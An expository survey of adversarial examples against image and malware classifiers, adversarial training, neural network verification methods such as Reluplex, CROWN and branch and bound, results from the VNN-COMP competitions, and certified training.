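# Robustness Guarantees and Certificates for Machine Learning Models as a European Research Goal

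## Adversarial examples and what a robustness certificate states

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a computer file, to one of a fixed set of classes. A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that no change to a particular input, within stated limits, can alter the class that the model outputs. Researchers began to want such proofs after they discovered in 2013 that someone could make otherwise accurate classifiers fail almost at will by making tiny, deliberate changes to their inputs. The European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI (ELSA), an EU-funded research network, later made such proofs a declared research goal.

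### The discovery

Two groups discovered the problem independently, one of them through work on computer security. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first presented at a conference in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues studied classifiers that tell malicious PDF files from harmless ones by counting keywords in each file's structure. An attacker can easily add material to a malicious file, but removing material tends to corrupt it. The group therefore treated the attack as an optimisation problem. If g(x) is the classifier's score for a file x, with positive values meaning "malicious", the attacker looks for the file that makes g(x) as small as possible while keeping the number of added keywords under a limit. Starting from the original file, the attacker computes the gradient (the direction in which the score changes fastest), takes a step that lowers the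 score, returns to the nearest permitted point if the step exceeded the limit, and repeats. Five to ten added keywords were almost always enough to get past a linear classifier, which simply adds up weighted keyword counts. An attacker who had never seen the classifier's weights and trained a substitute on 100 files did only slightly worse.

The other group worked on image recognition. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change that would make a network misclassify an image. They found a barely visible one for every sample they tried, in every network they studied. They called the altered images adversarial examples, a name still used today. For AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, the average distortion was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), which is less than two grey levels out of 255.

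Random noise is much less likely to make a network misclassify an image than deliberately chosen changes of similar size. On MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, chosen changes with an average size of 0.058 made one network misclassify every training image, while random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors. The effect was not limited to one training run. Szegedy and colleagues split the training images into two halves and trained a network on each. Adversarial examples built against the first network, with the changes magnified to size 0.1, still caused 43% errors on the second, while noise of the same size caused under 3%.

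A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed an explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of n input values, and an attacker may shift each value by at most ε. If the attacker increases the values with positive weights and decreases those with negative weights, each by ε, the score rises by ε·m·n, where m is the average absolute value of the weights. This total grows with n, and images have thousands of values, so changes that are individually invisible can together change the score a lot. They argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same method to work, so a single step along the sign of the gradient is a fast attack. When each pixel could move by a quarter of the range from black to white, the error rate of logistic regression, a linear model, rose from 1.6% to 99% on the task of telling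 3s from 7s.

### Adversarial training and the missing proof

The obvious remedy is to put attacked images into the training set. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with their one-step attack and brought the error of a network on attacked digits down from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, then gave adversarial training its standard form, as a min-max problem:

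min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label, δ for the change to the image, and L for the loss, a number that is large when the network is wrong. The inner part finds the worst permitted change to each image, and the outer part adjusts the weights to keep the loss low even under that change. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent for the inner part. This method starts at a random point within the limit and repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the loss, moving the result back inside the limit whenever it leaves.

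If the inner problem could be solved exactly, a small enough loss would amount to a guarantee, because a loss that is small at the worst point is small everywhere. Nobody can solve it exactly for a network of ordinary size trained in this way. The search finds a harmful change, and the loss at that change is at most the loss at the worst one. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on certifiable networks, points out that training therefore reduces only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. The gap between that bound and the worst-case loss is unknown.

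Mądry and colleagues knew this and checked whether their search was missing worse points. For each of a handful of images, they restarted the search from 100,000 random points, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but conceded that isolated worse points might exist. This is respectable evidence and has held up well, but it only shows what a search found. A small colour image has 3,072 values, so the region of permitted changes has 2^3072 corners, and 100,000 starting points cover very little of it.

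On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32×32 colour images in ten classes, their network kept 46% accuracy under the strongest attack they tried. According to Brau and colleagues, the record on that dataset has since risen to 74%, with the help of 300 million artificially generated training images. A better attack could still lower either figure.

### Defences published and broken

Adversarial training held up, unlike most rival defences. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025), a critique of what certified robustness offers in practice, traces the early sequence of attacks and defences. Adversarial training countered one-step attacks, and multi-step attacks followed. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, countered those until other researchers broke it.

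*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that had just been accepted at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and attacked each under the conditions in which it had been claimed secure. Seven of the nine made the gradient useless to attacks that follow it, but did not remove the adversarial examples. For example, a defence might filter every image to remove hostile changes before classification. If the filter includes a step such as rounding, it has no usable gradient and the standard attack stalls. But a filtered image looks almost the same as the original, so the attacker can run the filter as usual in the forward direction and leave it out when computing the gradient backwards. Where a defence relied on randomness, Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random draws. They broke six of the seven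 defences completely and one partially. Without any adversarial training added, four of the seven dropped to 0% accuracy and two more to below 10%. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy, close to the figure originally reported.

A similar problem had already appeared in 2013. Biggio and colleagues at first found neural networks much harder to evade than linear classifiers, because the score was nearly flat around many malicious files and the gradient gave the attack no direction. Many more attacks succeeded once they added a term that steered the search towards regions full of legitimate files, which showed that the networks had seemed robust because the original attack was weak.

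Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of spoiled gradients, such as a one-step attack doing better than a multi-step one, and said that the list might not catch every case. Other researchers nonetheless began to treat the absence of these signs as sufficient evidence that gradients were not spoiled. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the five signs do not characterise all cases and cannot support a conclusive test.

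Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one successful attack, while a defender has to show that none exists. An experiment can show that an attack succeeds, but no number of experiments can show that every possible attack fails. Athalye and colleagues left two other ICLR papers out of their study because those papers came with proofs.

### What a certificate states

Szegedy and colleagues, who discovered adversarial examples, also considered how to rule them out mathematically. For each layer of AlexNet, they computed an upper bound on how far the layer can stretch the distance between two inputs, and they noted that small bounds would guarantee the absence of adversarial examples. The eight bounds multiply to about 790,000, which is too large to give a useful guarantee. Describing what a useful guarantee would look like requires some exact terms.

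A threat model is a statement of which attackers and which changes a claim of robustness covers. Biggio and colleagues broke it down into the attacker's goal, her knowledge of the system and her capability to alter the data. For a certificate the first two usually take their most pessimistic values: any change of class counts as a success, and the attacker may know everything about the model. Only the size of the change has a limit. To measure size, most work uses an ℓp norm. If δ is the list of differences between the altered input and the original, then

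- the ℓ2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²);
- the ℓ∞ norm is the largest single difference, max |δᵢ|.

A classifier f is robust at a point x with radius ε if f(x′) = f(x) for every input x′ whose distance from x is at most ε. Because the definition covers every such input, it rules out any attack within that distance that would change the classification, including attacks nobody has invented yet.

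A verifier is a program that receives a classifier, an input and a radius and tries to decide whether this statement is true. *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, by Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, distinguishes three outcomes. The property holds, it does not hold, or the result is unknown, for example because time ran out. A verifier is sound if every property it declares proven is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it always ends with a proof or a counterexample. Unsoundness is the more serious flaw because it can lead a verifier to declare a false property proven, while an incomplete verifier may leave a true one unproven.

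That can happen through ordinary programming problems, because the theorems assume exact real numbers and computers round them. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler, Syeda and Murray found exploitable flaws in the reference code of one published certification method. In one demonstration, the code certified a model as robust on 98.42% of the MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance.

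A certificate is a proof, computed for a given model and input, that no change within the radius alters the prediction. Brau and colleagues use the word for the radius that a certification program returns, which is nearly equivalent. A complete verifier can also be used to find a radius by running it repeatedly, with a larger ε when the prediction holds and a smaller one when it doesn't, to approach the largest ε for which it holds.

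### Robust and provably robust

In *Certification of Adversarial Robustness*, a talk to ELSA's general assembly, Brau (2025) listed improving robustness and certifying it as separate requirements. Either can occur without the other, though people often conflate them. For example, an adversarially trained network may be hard to fool even though nobody has a practical way to prove it.

A linear classifier, by contrast, is easy to certify but may be very fragile. Its decision boundary is flat, so the distance from an input to the boundary has a simple formula. If the score is w·x + b, the exact ℓ2 radius is |w·x + b| divided by the Euclidean length of w, and the exact ℓ∞ radius is |w·x + b| divided by the sum of the absolute weights. No verifier is needed, and the result is never "unknown". Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression on 3s and 7s that had a 99% error rate under their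 one-step attack. For a linear model this attack is provably the worst possible, so the error rate is exact, and only about 1% of inputs can be certified as correctly classified at the attack's radius.

For deep networks, the exact robust accuracy is usually infeasible to compute, so researchers report two substitutes. Empirical robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the attacks tried. Certified robust accuracy is the share that the model classifies correctly and with a certificate at the chosen radius. The true value lies between them. Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly, attacks flip 25 of those, and a sound verifier proves 50 robust. Empirical robust accuracy is then 65% and certified robust accuracy is 50%. The remaining 15 images are unresolved, because a better attack might flip them or a better verifier might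 prove them robust. A low certified accuracy can therefore result from a fragile model or a weak method of proof, and the figure alone is not enough to determine which.

### How large the usual radii are

Certified accuracies mean little without a sense of how large the certified radius is. A 32×32 colour image, like those in CIFAR-10, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Each is an integer from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to the range from 0 to 1.

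A common ℓ2 radius in this literature is 36/255, or about 0.14. An attacker can use all of it to move one value of one pixel, such as its red component, by 36 levels, or can spread it evenly over all 3,072 values. The square root of 3,072 is about 55.4, so an even spread moves each value by 36/55.4, or roughly 0.65 of a level, which is less than the smallest step an ordinary image file can store. An ℓ2 radius of 1 is enough to take a single value from black to white, or to shift all of them by about 4.6 levels.

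The changes a certificate covers depend on its norm as well as its radius. Athalye and colleagues attacked several defences with a claimed ℓ∞ radius of 0.031, or about 8/255, which allows every value to shift by 8 levels at once. That shift has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, twelve times the ℓ2 radius of 36/255. A shift of 36 levels on a single value, however, is within the ℓ2 limit but far outside the ℓ∞ limit. A certificate for either threat model therefore omits some changes that the other would cover.

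Changes within these radii are trivial to a human viewer but not to an ordinary network. Brau and colleagues plot the margin, the gap between the scores of the predicted class and its closest rival, for a conventionally trained network around one CIFAR-10 image. The margin falls from a seemingly large 10.2 to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07, half of 36/255. Spread evenly across the image, a change of that size alters each value by about a third of a grey level.

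### Stable does not mean correct

The definition of robustness compares two outputs of the model, f(x′) and f(x), and does not refer to the correct label. If the model misclassifies a lorry as a ship, a certificate establishes that it will also classify every image within the radius as a ship. Cullen and colleagues prefer to say that a certificate bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different predicted class, which may not be the nearest adversarial example. They give the example of a classifier that returns the same output for every input, which is useless but can be certified everywhere.

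Certified robust accuracy avoids this problem only because it counts correct predictions, which requires a test set with known labels. A model in use receives inputs without labels. Brau and colleagues observe that certifying correctness there would require access to the truth at the moment of prediction, and no current method comes close to providing that. The input may also have been an adversarial example from the start, in which case the proof can apply to the answer the attacker wanted. The consequences of this for security are still disputed.

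## Proving properties of trained networks: exact verification from 2017 on

A verifier has to cover infinitely many altered inputs in a finite time. This is possible for neural networks that use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a very common type, because each consists of finitely many linear pieces. Each neuron computes a weighted sum z of values from the previous layer and outputs ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A neuron is active if z is positive, in which case it passes z on, and otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0. Once the state of every neuron is fixed, the rest of the calculation is linear, and computers solve linear problems well.

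Attempts before 2017 had modest results. Pulina and Tacchella, in Italy, verified networks with at most 20 hidden neurons (neurons between the input and the output). In 2016 Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues at Oxford replaced the infinite neighbourhood of an input with a finite set of points and checked, layer by layer, that they all received the same label. Katz, Barrett and colleagues objected in *Reluplex* (2017) that such a result holds only if the finite set properly represents the whole neighbourhood, and their own method covers all of it.

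### From a network to a list of constraints

Take a network with one input and two neurons:

f(x) = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1

Suppose someone wants to prove that f stays positive on the whole interval. A verifier can write the network down as constraints, with separate variables for the values before and after each ReLU, and add the opposite of the claim:

- −1 ≤ x ≤ 1
- z₁ = x and z₂ = −x
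- y₁ = ReLU(z₁) and y₂ = ReLU(z₂)
- f = 1.5 − y₁ − y₂
- f ≤ 0

If some set of values satisfies every line, its x is a counterexample; otherwise the claim is true. This case is easy to check by hand because ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is the absolute value of x. So f(x) = 1.5 − |x|, which never falls below 0.5.

That shortcut doesn't work for networks with thousands of neurons, but their constraints have the same form. For an image classifier, each altered value x′ᵢ must satisfy xᵢ − ε ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ xᵢ + ε, which is the ℓ∞ threat model. The last line becomes the condition that some other class scores at least as high as the predicted one. An ℓ2 limit would add squared terms, so ℓ∞ is more convenient for this kind of proof. With ℓ∞ limits, everything in the list is linear except the ReLU lines, which cause all the difficulty.

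### Reluplex and the collision avoidance networks

Katz and colleagues at Stanford worked on a real application, ACAS Xu, which advises unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. Its developers had stored the advice in a table of over 2 GB, which raised concerns about fitting it into certified aircraft hardware. An array of 45 small networks could replace the table and needed less than 3 MB. Each network takes five measurements, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and outputs scores for five kinds of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong left or right turn. Developers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network can still fail between the tested points.

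Each of these networks has 300 ReLUs, and each ReLU has two states. Checking every combination of states is infeasible because it would require solving 2^300 linear problems, or about 2 × 10^90.

Katz and colleagues avoided most of that work by postponing the choice. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. Simplex starts from values that satisfy the equations but may exceed some limits, and adjusts one variable after another until all limits hold or no helpful adjustment is left. Reluplex also lets y differ from ReLU(z) temporarily. Once all the limits hold, it picks a mismatched pair, changes y or z so that y = ReLU(z), and repairs any limits this breaks. It splits the problem into two cases, z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0, only after repairing the same pair five times.

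In the example, the linear lines alone allow x = 0 and y₁ = y₂ = 0.75, which gives f = 0. Both ReLU lines fail, since ReLU(0) is 0. Raising x to 0.75 satisfies the first, but then z₂ is −0.75, so y₂ must be 0 and f rises to 0.75. No series of repairs can succeed, so the program eventually splits the problem into two cases, x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0. If x ≥ 0, then y₁ = x and y₂ = 0, so f = 1.5 − x is at least 0.5, which contradicts f ≤ 0. The case x ≤ 0 leads to the same contradiction, which proves that f ≤ 0 is impossible.

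A single split settled both neurons in this small network. Something similar often happened with ACAS Xu, where splitting about 10% of the ReLUs tightened the limits on the others enough to fix their states. In a comparison on eight simple problems, with a limit of four hours each, Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, solved three. Of four general-purpose logic solvers, two solved two problems each and the other two solved none.

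Realistic properties took far longer to check. One was that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. A low score means good advice. Reluplex proved this property for 41 networks in about 110 hours of total computing time and timed out on the remaining four. For another property it found a counterexample, an input for which a network's output was inconsistent with the original table. Simulations had already given signs of the discrepancy, and the plan was to retrain the network.

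Katz and colleagues also tested robustness at five inputs of one network. At one input, Reluplex found an adversarial example within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.05 and proved that there is none within 0.025. At another, a proof took 6 seconds for a radius of 0.01 and about four hours for a radius of 0.1, because a larger region leaves more neurons undecided.

### Why every complete verifier has bad cases

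The same paper proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a given property. The problem is in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly, because one can check a counterexample by running the network on it. An NP-complete problem is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP. No known algorithm solves any NP-complete problem in time that grows only polynomially with its size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

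The argument translates a problem already known to be NP-complete, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause holds. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "not c" is 1 − c, and a network can compute the whole clause as

1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + (1 − c)))

If at least one of the three terms is 1, the ReLU receives 0 or less and the result is 1. If all three are 0, the result is 0. The network outputs the sum of the results for n clauses, which equals n exactly when every clause holds. So a verifier that can decide whether this output ever reaches n can solve 3-SAT.

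Network inputs are real numbers, though, so the construction must prevent a solver from choosing a = 0.5. For each variable x, Katz and colleagues add an output ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε), with a very small ε, and require it to lie between 0 and ε. As printed, this does not exclude x = 0.5, where the sum is 0. Requiring x − ReLU(2x − 1) to be zero instead fixes the problem, because between 0 and 1 that expression is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. The conclusion therefore still holds.

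NP-completeness describes the worst case. A complete verifier may be fast on most networks that people build, but as far as anyone knows, there will always be some on which its running time becomes impractically long.

### Mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer program is a linear problem in which some variables may only take whole values. It offers another exact way to write down a ReLU. Suppose z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. Four inequalities and a variable a that may only be 0 or 1 then express y = ReLU(z):

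y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u·a,  y ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

If a = 1, the second and fourth inequalities force y = z. If a = 0, the first and third force y = 0. A solver can then minimise the margin over all permitted inputs. A positive minimum proves that the network is robust on those inputs. If the minimum is negative, the solver returns the input that attains it as a counterexample.

Solvers usually begin by letting a take any value from 0 to 1, which makes the problem linear, and then fix it to 0 or 1 for one neuron after another. The amount of work depends heavily on l and u, because loose bounds make the linear version too permissive to be conclusive. Gurobi's results in the 2017 comparison are consistent with this, since it was quick whenever it could avoid splitting into cases and ran out of time whenever it could not. The approach has remained useful for small networks. *The 7th International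 Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes α,β-CROWN, the leading verifier, which combines a mixed-integer formulation by Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake with tight bounds computed beforehand.

### Bounding the output

Such bounds can prove a property on their own. A program can calculate a value that f never falls below, without finding the exact minimum of f. If that value is positive, the property holds.

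The simplest version is interval bound propagation, which passes a range for each value through the network layer by layer. In the example, x lies in [−1, 1], so z₁ and z₂ both lie in [−1, 1], and y₁ and y₂ both lie in [0, 1]. The lower bound on f is therefore 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, which is valid but too low to prove the property. The method is sound but incomplete because it treats y₁ and y₂ as independent. They cannot both be 1, since y₁ = 1 requires x = 1 and y₂ = 1 requires x = −1. In deep networks, the bounds get looser with each layer unless the network has been trained to keep its intervals narrow.

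CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues published in 2018, and DeepPoly, which Singh, Gehr and colleagues at ETH Zurich published in 2019, preserve the dependence on x. They enclose each undecided ReLU between two straight lines:

α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, at z = l and z = u. It is also the limit that the mixed-integer constraints impose when a may take any value from 0 to 1. With l = −1 and u = 1, the upper line is (z + 1)/2, so y₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 and y₂ ≤ (−x + 1)/2. Substituting both gives

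f ≥ 1.5 − (x + 1)/2 − (−x + 1)/2 = 0.5

The x cancels, and the bound proves that f is positive. It is even exact, since f(1) = 0.5.

In a larger network, the program works backwards from the output. It replaces each ReLU that lowers the output with its upper line and each ReLU that raises the output with its lower line. It then replaces each z with its weighted sum from the layer before, and repeats both steps until only input values are left. The result is a linear expression w·x + c that never exceeds the network's output within the region. Its minimum over an ℓ∞ region of radius ε is its value at the centre minus ε times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of w.

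The slope α can be chosen freely, but the choice greatly affects how tight the bounds are. For example, an upper bound on f requires the lower lines. With α = 0.5 for both neurons, the bound is 1.5, which is exact. With α = 1 for the first neuron and 0 for the second, the bound is 1.5 − x, which can be as high as 2.5. A later version, α-CROWN, therefore adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to make the bounds as tight as it can.

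Two European verifiers, PyRAT from the French research institute CEA-List and CORA from the Technical University of Munich, keep track of the dependence on x with zonotopes. A zonotope expresses each value as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns, each of which ranges from −1 to 1. Weighted sums preserve this form exactly, and each undecided ReLU adds one new unknown for its error. On [−1, 1] a ReLU lies between z/2 and z/2 + 1/2, so

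y₁ = x/2 + 1/4 + e₁/4 and y₂ = −x/2 + 1/4 + e₂/4

The terms with x cancel again, and f = 1 − e₁/4 − e₂/4, which is at least 0.5.

### Branch and bound

Straight-line bounds are sometimes too loose to settle a property. Let g(x) = 0.25 + ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) on the same interval. Its true minimum is 0.25, but the best available lines give a lower bound of only −0.25, so a verifier that relies on them must return "unknown".

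Branch and bound combines these quickly computed bounds with case splits like those in Reluplex. It is natural to split g at x = 0.5, where the second ReLU switches on. To the left, that ReLU is 0 and g is at least 0.25. To the right, both ReLUs are active and g = 1.25 − x, which is also at least 0.25. With a split, plain intervals are also enough for the earlier example. On [0, 1], y₂ is 0 and y₁ is at most 1, so f is at least 0.5, and the same argument applies to the other half.

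In general, the program discards every piece whose lower bound is positive and splits the others further. It can stop early if it finds a counterexample. In the worst case it continues until it has fixed the state of every neuron, when each piece is a linear problem it can solve exactly. This restores completeness but can require up to 2^n pieces for n neurons. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, most of them at Oxford, gave this general description of verifying such networks in 2018, and the α,β-CROWN team cites their work as the source of its branch and bound.

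A program can split either the input region or the states of neurons. Splitting the input region works well with five inputs, as in ACAS Xu, but is hardly feasible with the 3,072 values of a small colour image. PyRAT therefore splits the input region for small problems and neuron states for larger networks, while CORA splits both at once. α,β-CROWN uses the conditions from each split to compute its bounds and processes many pieces in parallel on a graphics processor. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, more closely resembles Reluplex. It uses a technique from logic solvers that records which combinations of neuron states led to a contradiction, so that the search need not try them again.

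### What verifiers can prove within minutes

Researchers have compared verifiers every year since 2020 in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) sets out the rules. A benchmark is a set of related questions, each with a network, a property and a time limit, and the time limits in a benchmark may total at most six hours. All programs run on rented hardware of equal cost. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, no answer earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 150. The best program on each benchmark receives a score of 100, and the others receive proportionally lower scores.

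The 2025 competition had 16 regular benchmarks, which at least half of the participants had voted for, and 9 extended ones with fewer votes. Eight teams entered and one withdrew. α,β-CROWN won, followed by NeuralSAT, PyRAT and CORA.

The 2026 competition was larger, with 13 programs, 24 regular benchmarks and 6 extended ones. Ladner and colleagues again list α,β-CROWN first in the regular track, with 2,344 points. The newcomer Vibecheck came second with 2,279, PyRAT third with 1,814, NeuralSAT fourth with 1,726 and CORA sixth with 1,056. Vibecheck's makers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant.

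α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the regular track, or 94%, but its success varied a lot between benchmarks. The table shows eight of them from 2026. The columns "Proven" and "Refuted" count the answers of α,β-CROWN.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Input values | Questions | Proven | Refuted | Solved by α,β-CROWN | Solved by PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 100% | 100% |
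| safeNLP (sentences) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 100% | 96.9% |
| MalBeWare (malware) | 102,000 to 1.5 million | about 4,000 | 150 | 121 | 29 | 100% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 80.0% | 59.5% |
| TinyImageNet (images) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 139 | 38 | 88.5% | 55.0% |
| Vision transformers (images) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 61.5% | 35.0% |
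| Traffic signs (images) | 905,000 to 1.7 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 45 | 0 | 36 | 80.0% | 2.2% |
| VGGNet16 (images) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 100% | 83.3% |

The clearest progress is on ACAS Xu. Three programs solved all 186 questions in less than two minutes each, and CORA solved 98.9%. PyRAT took less than 3 seconds for each of the 45 proofs at the start of the published list of running times. These are apparently proofs of the property that took Reluplex 110 hours and that it could not settle for four networks. Part of the speedup comes from hardware, since PyRAT ran on a machine with a graphics processor, but a speedup of thousands of times suggests that the algorithms are also much better.

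The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The largest network in the table, with 138 million parameters, was fully solved, while the vision transformers, with under 80,000, were among the hardest. Some of the 18 questions about the large network allow only a single pixel to change, which leaves most neurons with a fixed state. Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, multiply values together and use functions more complicated than ReLU, so straight lines enclose these operations less tightly. The vision transformers were hard even though the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed this benchmark, had reduced the number of layers and simplified the design, and each value could change by only one grey level.

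On the traffic sign networks, which restrict most of their weights to +1 or −1, the programs found only counterexamples and proved no properties.

Proposers often choose hard questions on purpose, so these shares do not describe typical images. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, they removed images that plain CROWN could already verify. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University gave a better picture of a whole test set by running α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It ran out of time on 5% of the 60,000 questions, and on 14% for the worst network. These networks were trained with a method that other researchers, including Alessio Lomuscio of Imperial College London, had developed specifically to make verification easier. Kaulen worries that better training will have limited practical value if establishing the resulting guarantees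 takes too much computation. When he selected 60 questions from this set for the competition, most of them hard, α,β-CROWN solved 38 and PyRAT 16.

### Wrong answers

Ladner and colleagues counted 955 incorrect answers from one entrant, Agate, whose author blames a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, including 86 on the sentence benchmark, and nnenum, from Stony Brook, had 58. α,β-CROWN and CORA had one each, and PyRAT and Vibecheck had none. These counts include invalid or missing counterexamples as well as false proofs. PyRAT's developers say it guards against rounding errors when it runs on an ordinary processor.

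The true number of errors could be higher, because nobody knows the right answer to most questions in advance and the organisers penalise a claimed proof only if another program produces a valid counterexample. Under this rule, SobolBox, from the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, received full marks on two benchmarks for 59 and 20 "proven" answers that it had not proved. It samples a network at many points, searches around the most extreme outputs, and may answer "proven" if it finds no violation. Its author describes such answers as unsound. Sound verifiers reached the same totals, so the answers were probably right.

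ACT, from the University of New South Wales, is a more worrying case. It reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer questions, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. This could be an advance, but the benchmark excludes images for which a strong attack found an adversarial example, and its proposers warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks, so its perfect score needs independent confirmation.

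Some benchmarks are designed to catch such errors. For one of them, Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester generated 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable logic formulas and encoded each as a ReLU network, as in the NP-completeness proof, so the correct answers are known. CORA made its one error on this benchmark. α,β-CROWN made its one error on another, SoundnessBench, which contains synthetic questions with counterexamples that ordinary attacks are unlikely to find. Such tests can expose an unsound verifier but cannot show that a verifier is sound. The organisers eventually want to require each verifier to output its full proof.

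## Training networks so that they can be verified, 2018 to 2026

Adversarial training can make a network hard to fool without making it easier to verify. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), a comparison of training methods that ELSA helped to fund, describes a seven-layer network trained adversarially on CIFAR-10. The network kept 72.41% accuracy under strong attacks at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. A complete verifier spent up to 1,000 seconds on each of the first ten test images and proved none of them robust, so the paper puts the network's certified accuracy at about 0%.

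Certified training adjusts the network's weights, rather than the verifier, to make robustness easy to prove. This usually lowers clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly.

### How bounds become too loose

Interval arithmetic can give bounds that are too wide in an ordinary network. Suppose every layer has two neurons, one that adds its two inputs and one that subtracts them, and leave out the ReLUs for simplicity. If both inputs lie between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic puts the first layer's values between −2 and 2 and the second layer's between −4 and 4. But the second layer computes 2x₁ and 2x₂, because the other terms cancel, and these stay between −2 and 2, so the intervals are twice as wide as they should be. Every further pair of layers doubles this factor, so after six layers the intervals are eight times too wide.

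Weights that cancel in this way do not harm classification, and ordinary training does nothing to remove them. Straight-line bounds would be exact in this example only because it has no ReLUs. Each undecided ReLU adds an error, which later layers can magnify. Loose bounds also leave more neurons undecided, so branch and bound needs more splits. Adversarial training does not address this directly, because it evaluates the network only at individual points.

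### Training on the bound itself

In 2018, several groups began to train networks on the bounds that verifiers compute. Whereas adversarial training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, certified training in its original form minimises an upper bound. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, credit the formula to Eric Wong and Zico Kolter:

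max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y) ≤ L(−m, y)

On the left is the worst-case loss, as in adversarial training, with f(x + δ) for the class scores of the altered image. On the right, m is a list of proven margins. Each mᵢ is a lower bound on the score of the correct class minus the score of class i, and it holds for every permitted change. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the right-hand side becomes

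log(1 + Σ exp(−mᵢ)), summed over all classes i other than y

A large positive mᵢ adds almost nothing to this sum, while a strongly negative one dominates it. If the result for an image is below log 2, or about 0.69, every mᵢ is positive, which proves that the image is robust. The bounds are computed from the weights by ordinary arithmetic, so gradient descent can adjust the weights to improve them.

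Wong and Kolter computed m with a convex outer bound. They let each undecided ReLU take any value in the triangle between its graph and the straight line joining the graph's two ends. The resulting set of reachable outputs is convex and contains all the real ones. Finding the smallest margin in that set is a linear problem. Every permitted solution to its companion problem, called the dual, gives a valid lower bound on that margin, so Wong and Kolter could use a quickly computed dual solution instead of finding the exact minimum.

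Mirman, Gehr and Vechev at ETH Zurich and Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues at DeepMind used plain intervals, which are much cruder. An interval training step takes only about twice as much computation as an ordinary one. But training at the full radius from the start is unstable because an untrained network's intervals are so wide. Gowal and colleagues therefore raised ε gradually from zero over hundreds of passes through the training data, while shifting emphasis from the ordinary loss to the bound. In 2021 Shi, Wang and colleagues shortened this phase with smaller initial weights and a penalty that stabilises the bounds.

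Intervals suit the ℓ∞ threat model because its permitted changes form a box. They are nearly useless for ℓ2 because, as Mao and colleagues point out, the smallest box around an ℓ2 ball of radius 1 covers the whole range of possible images.

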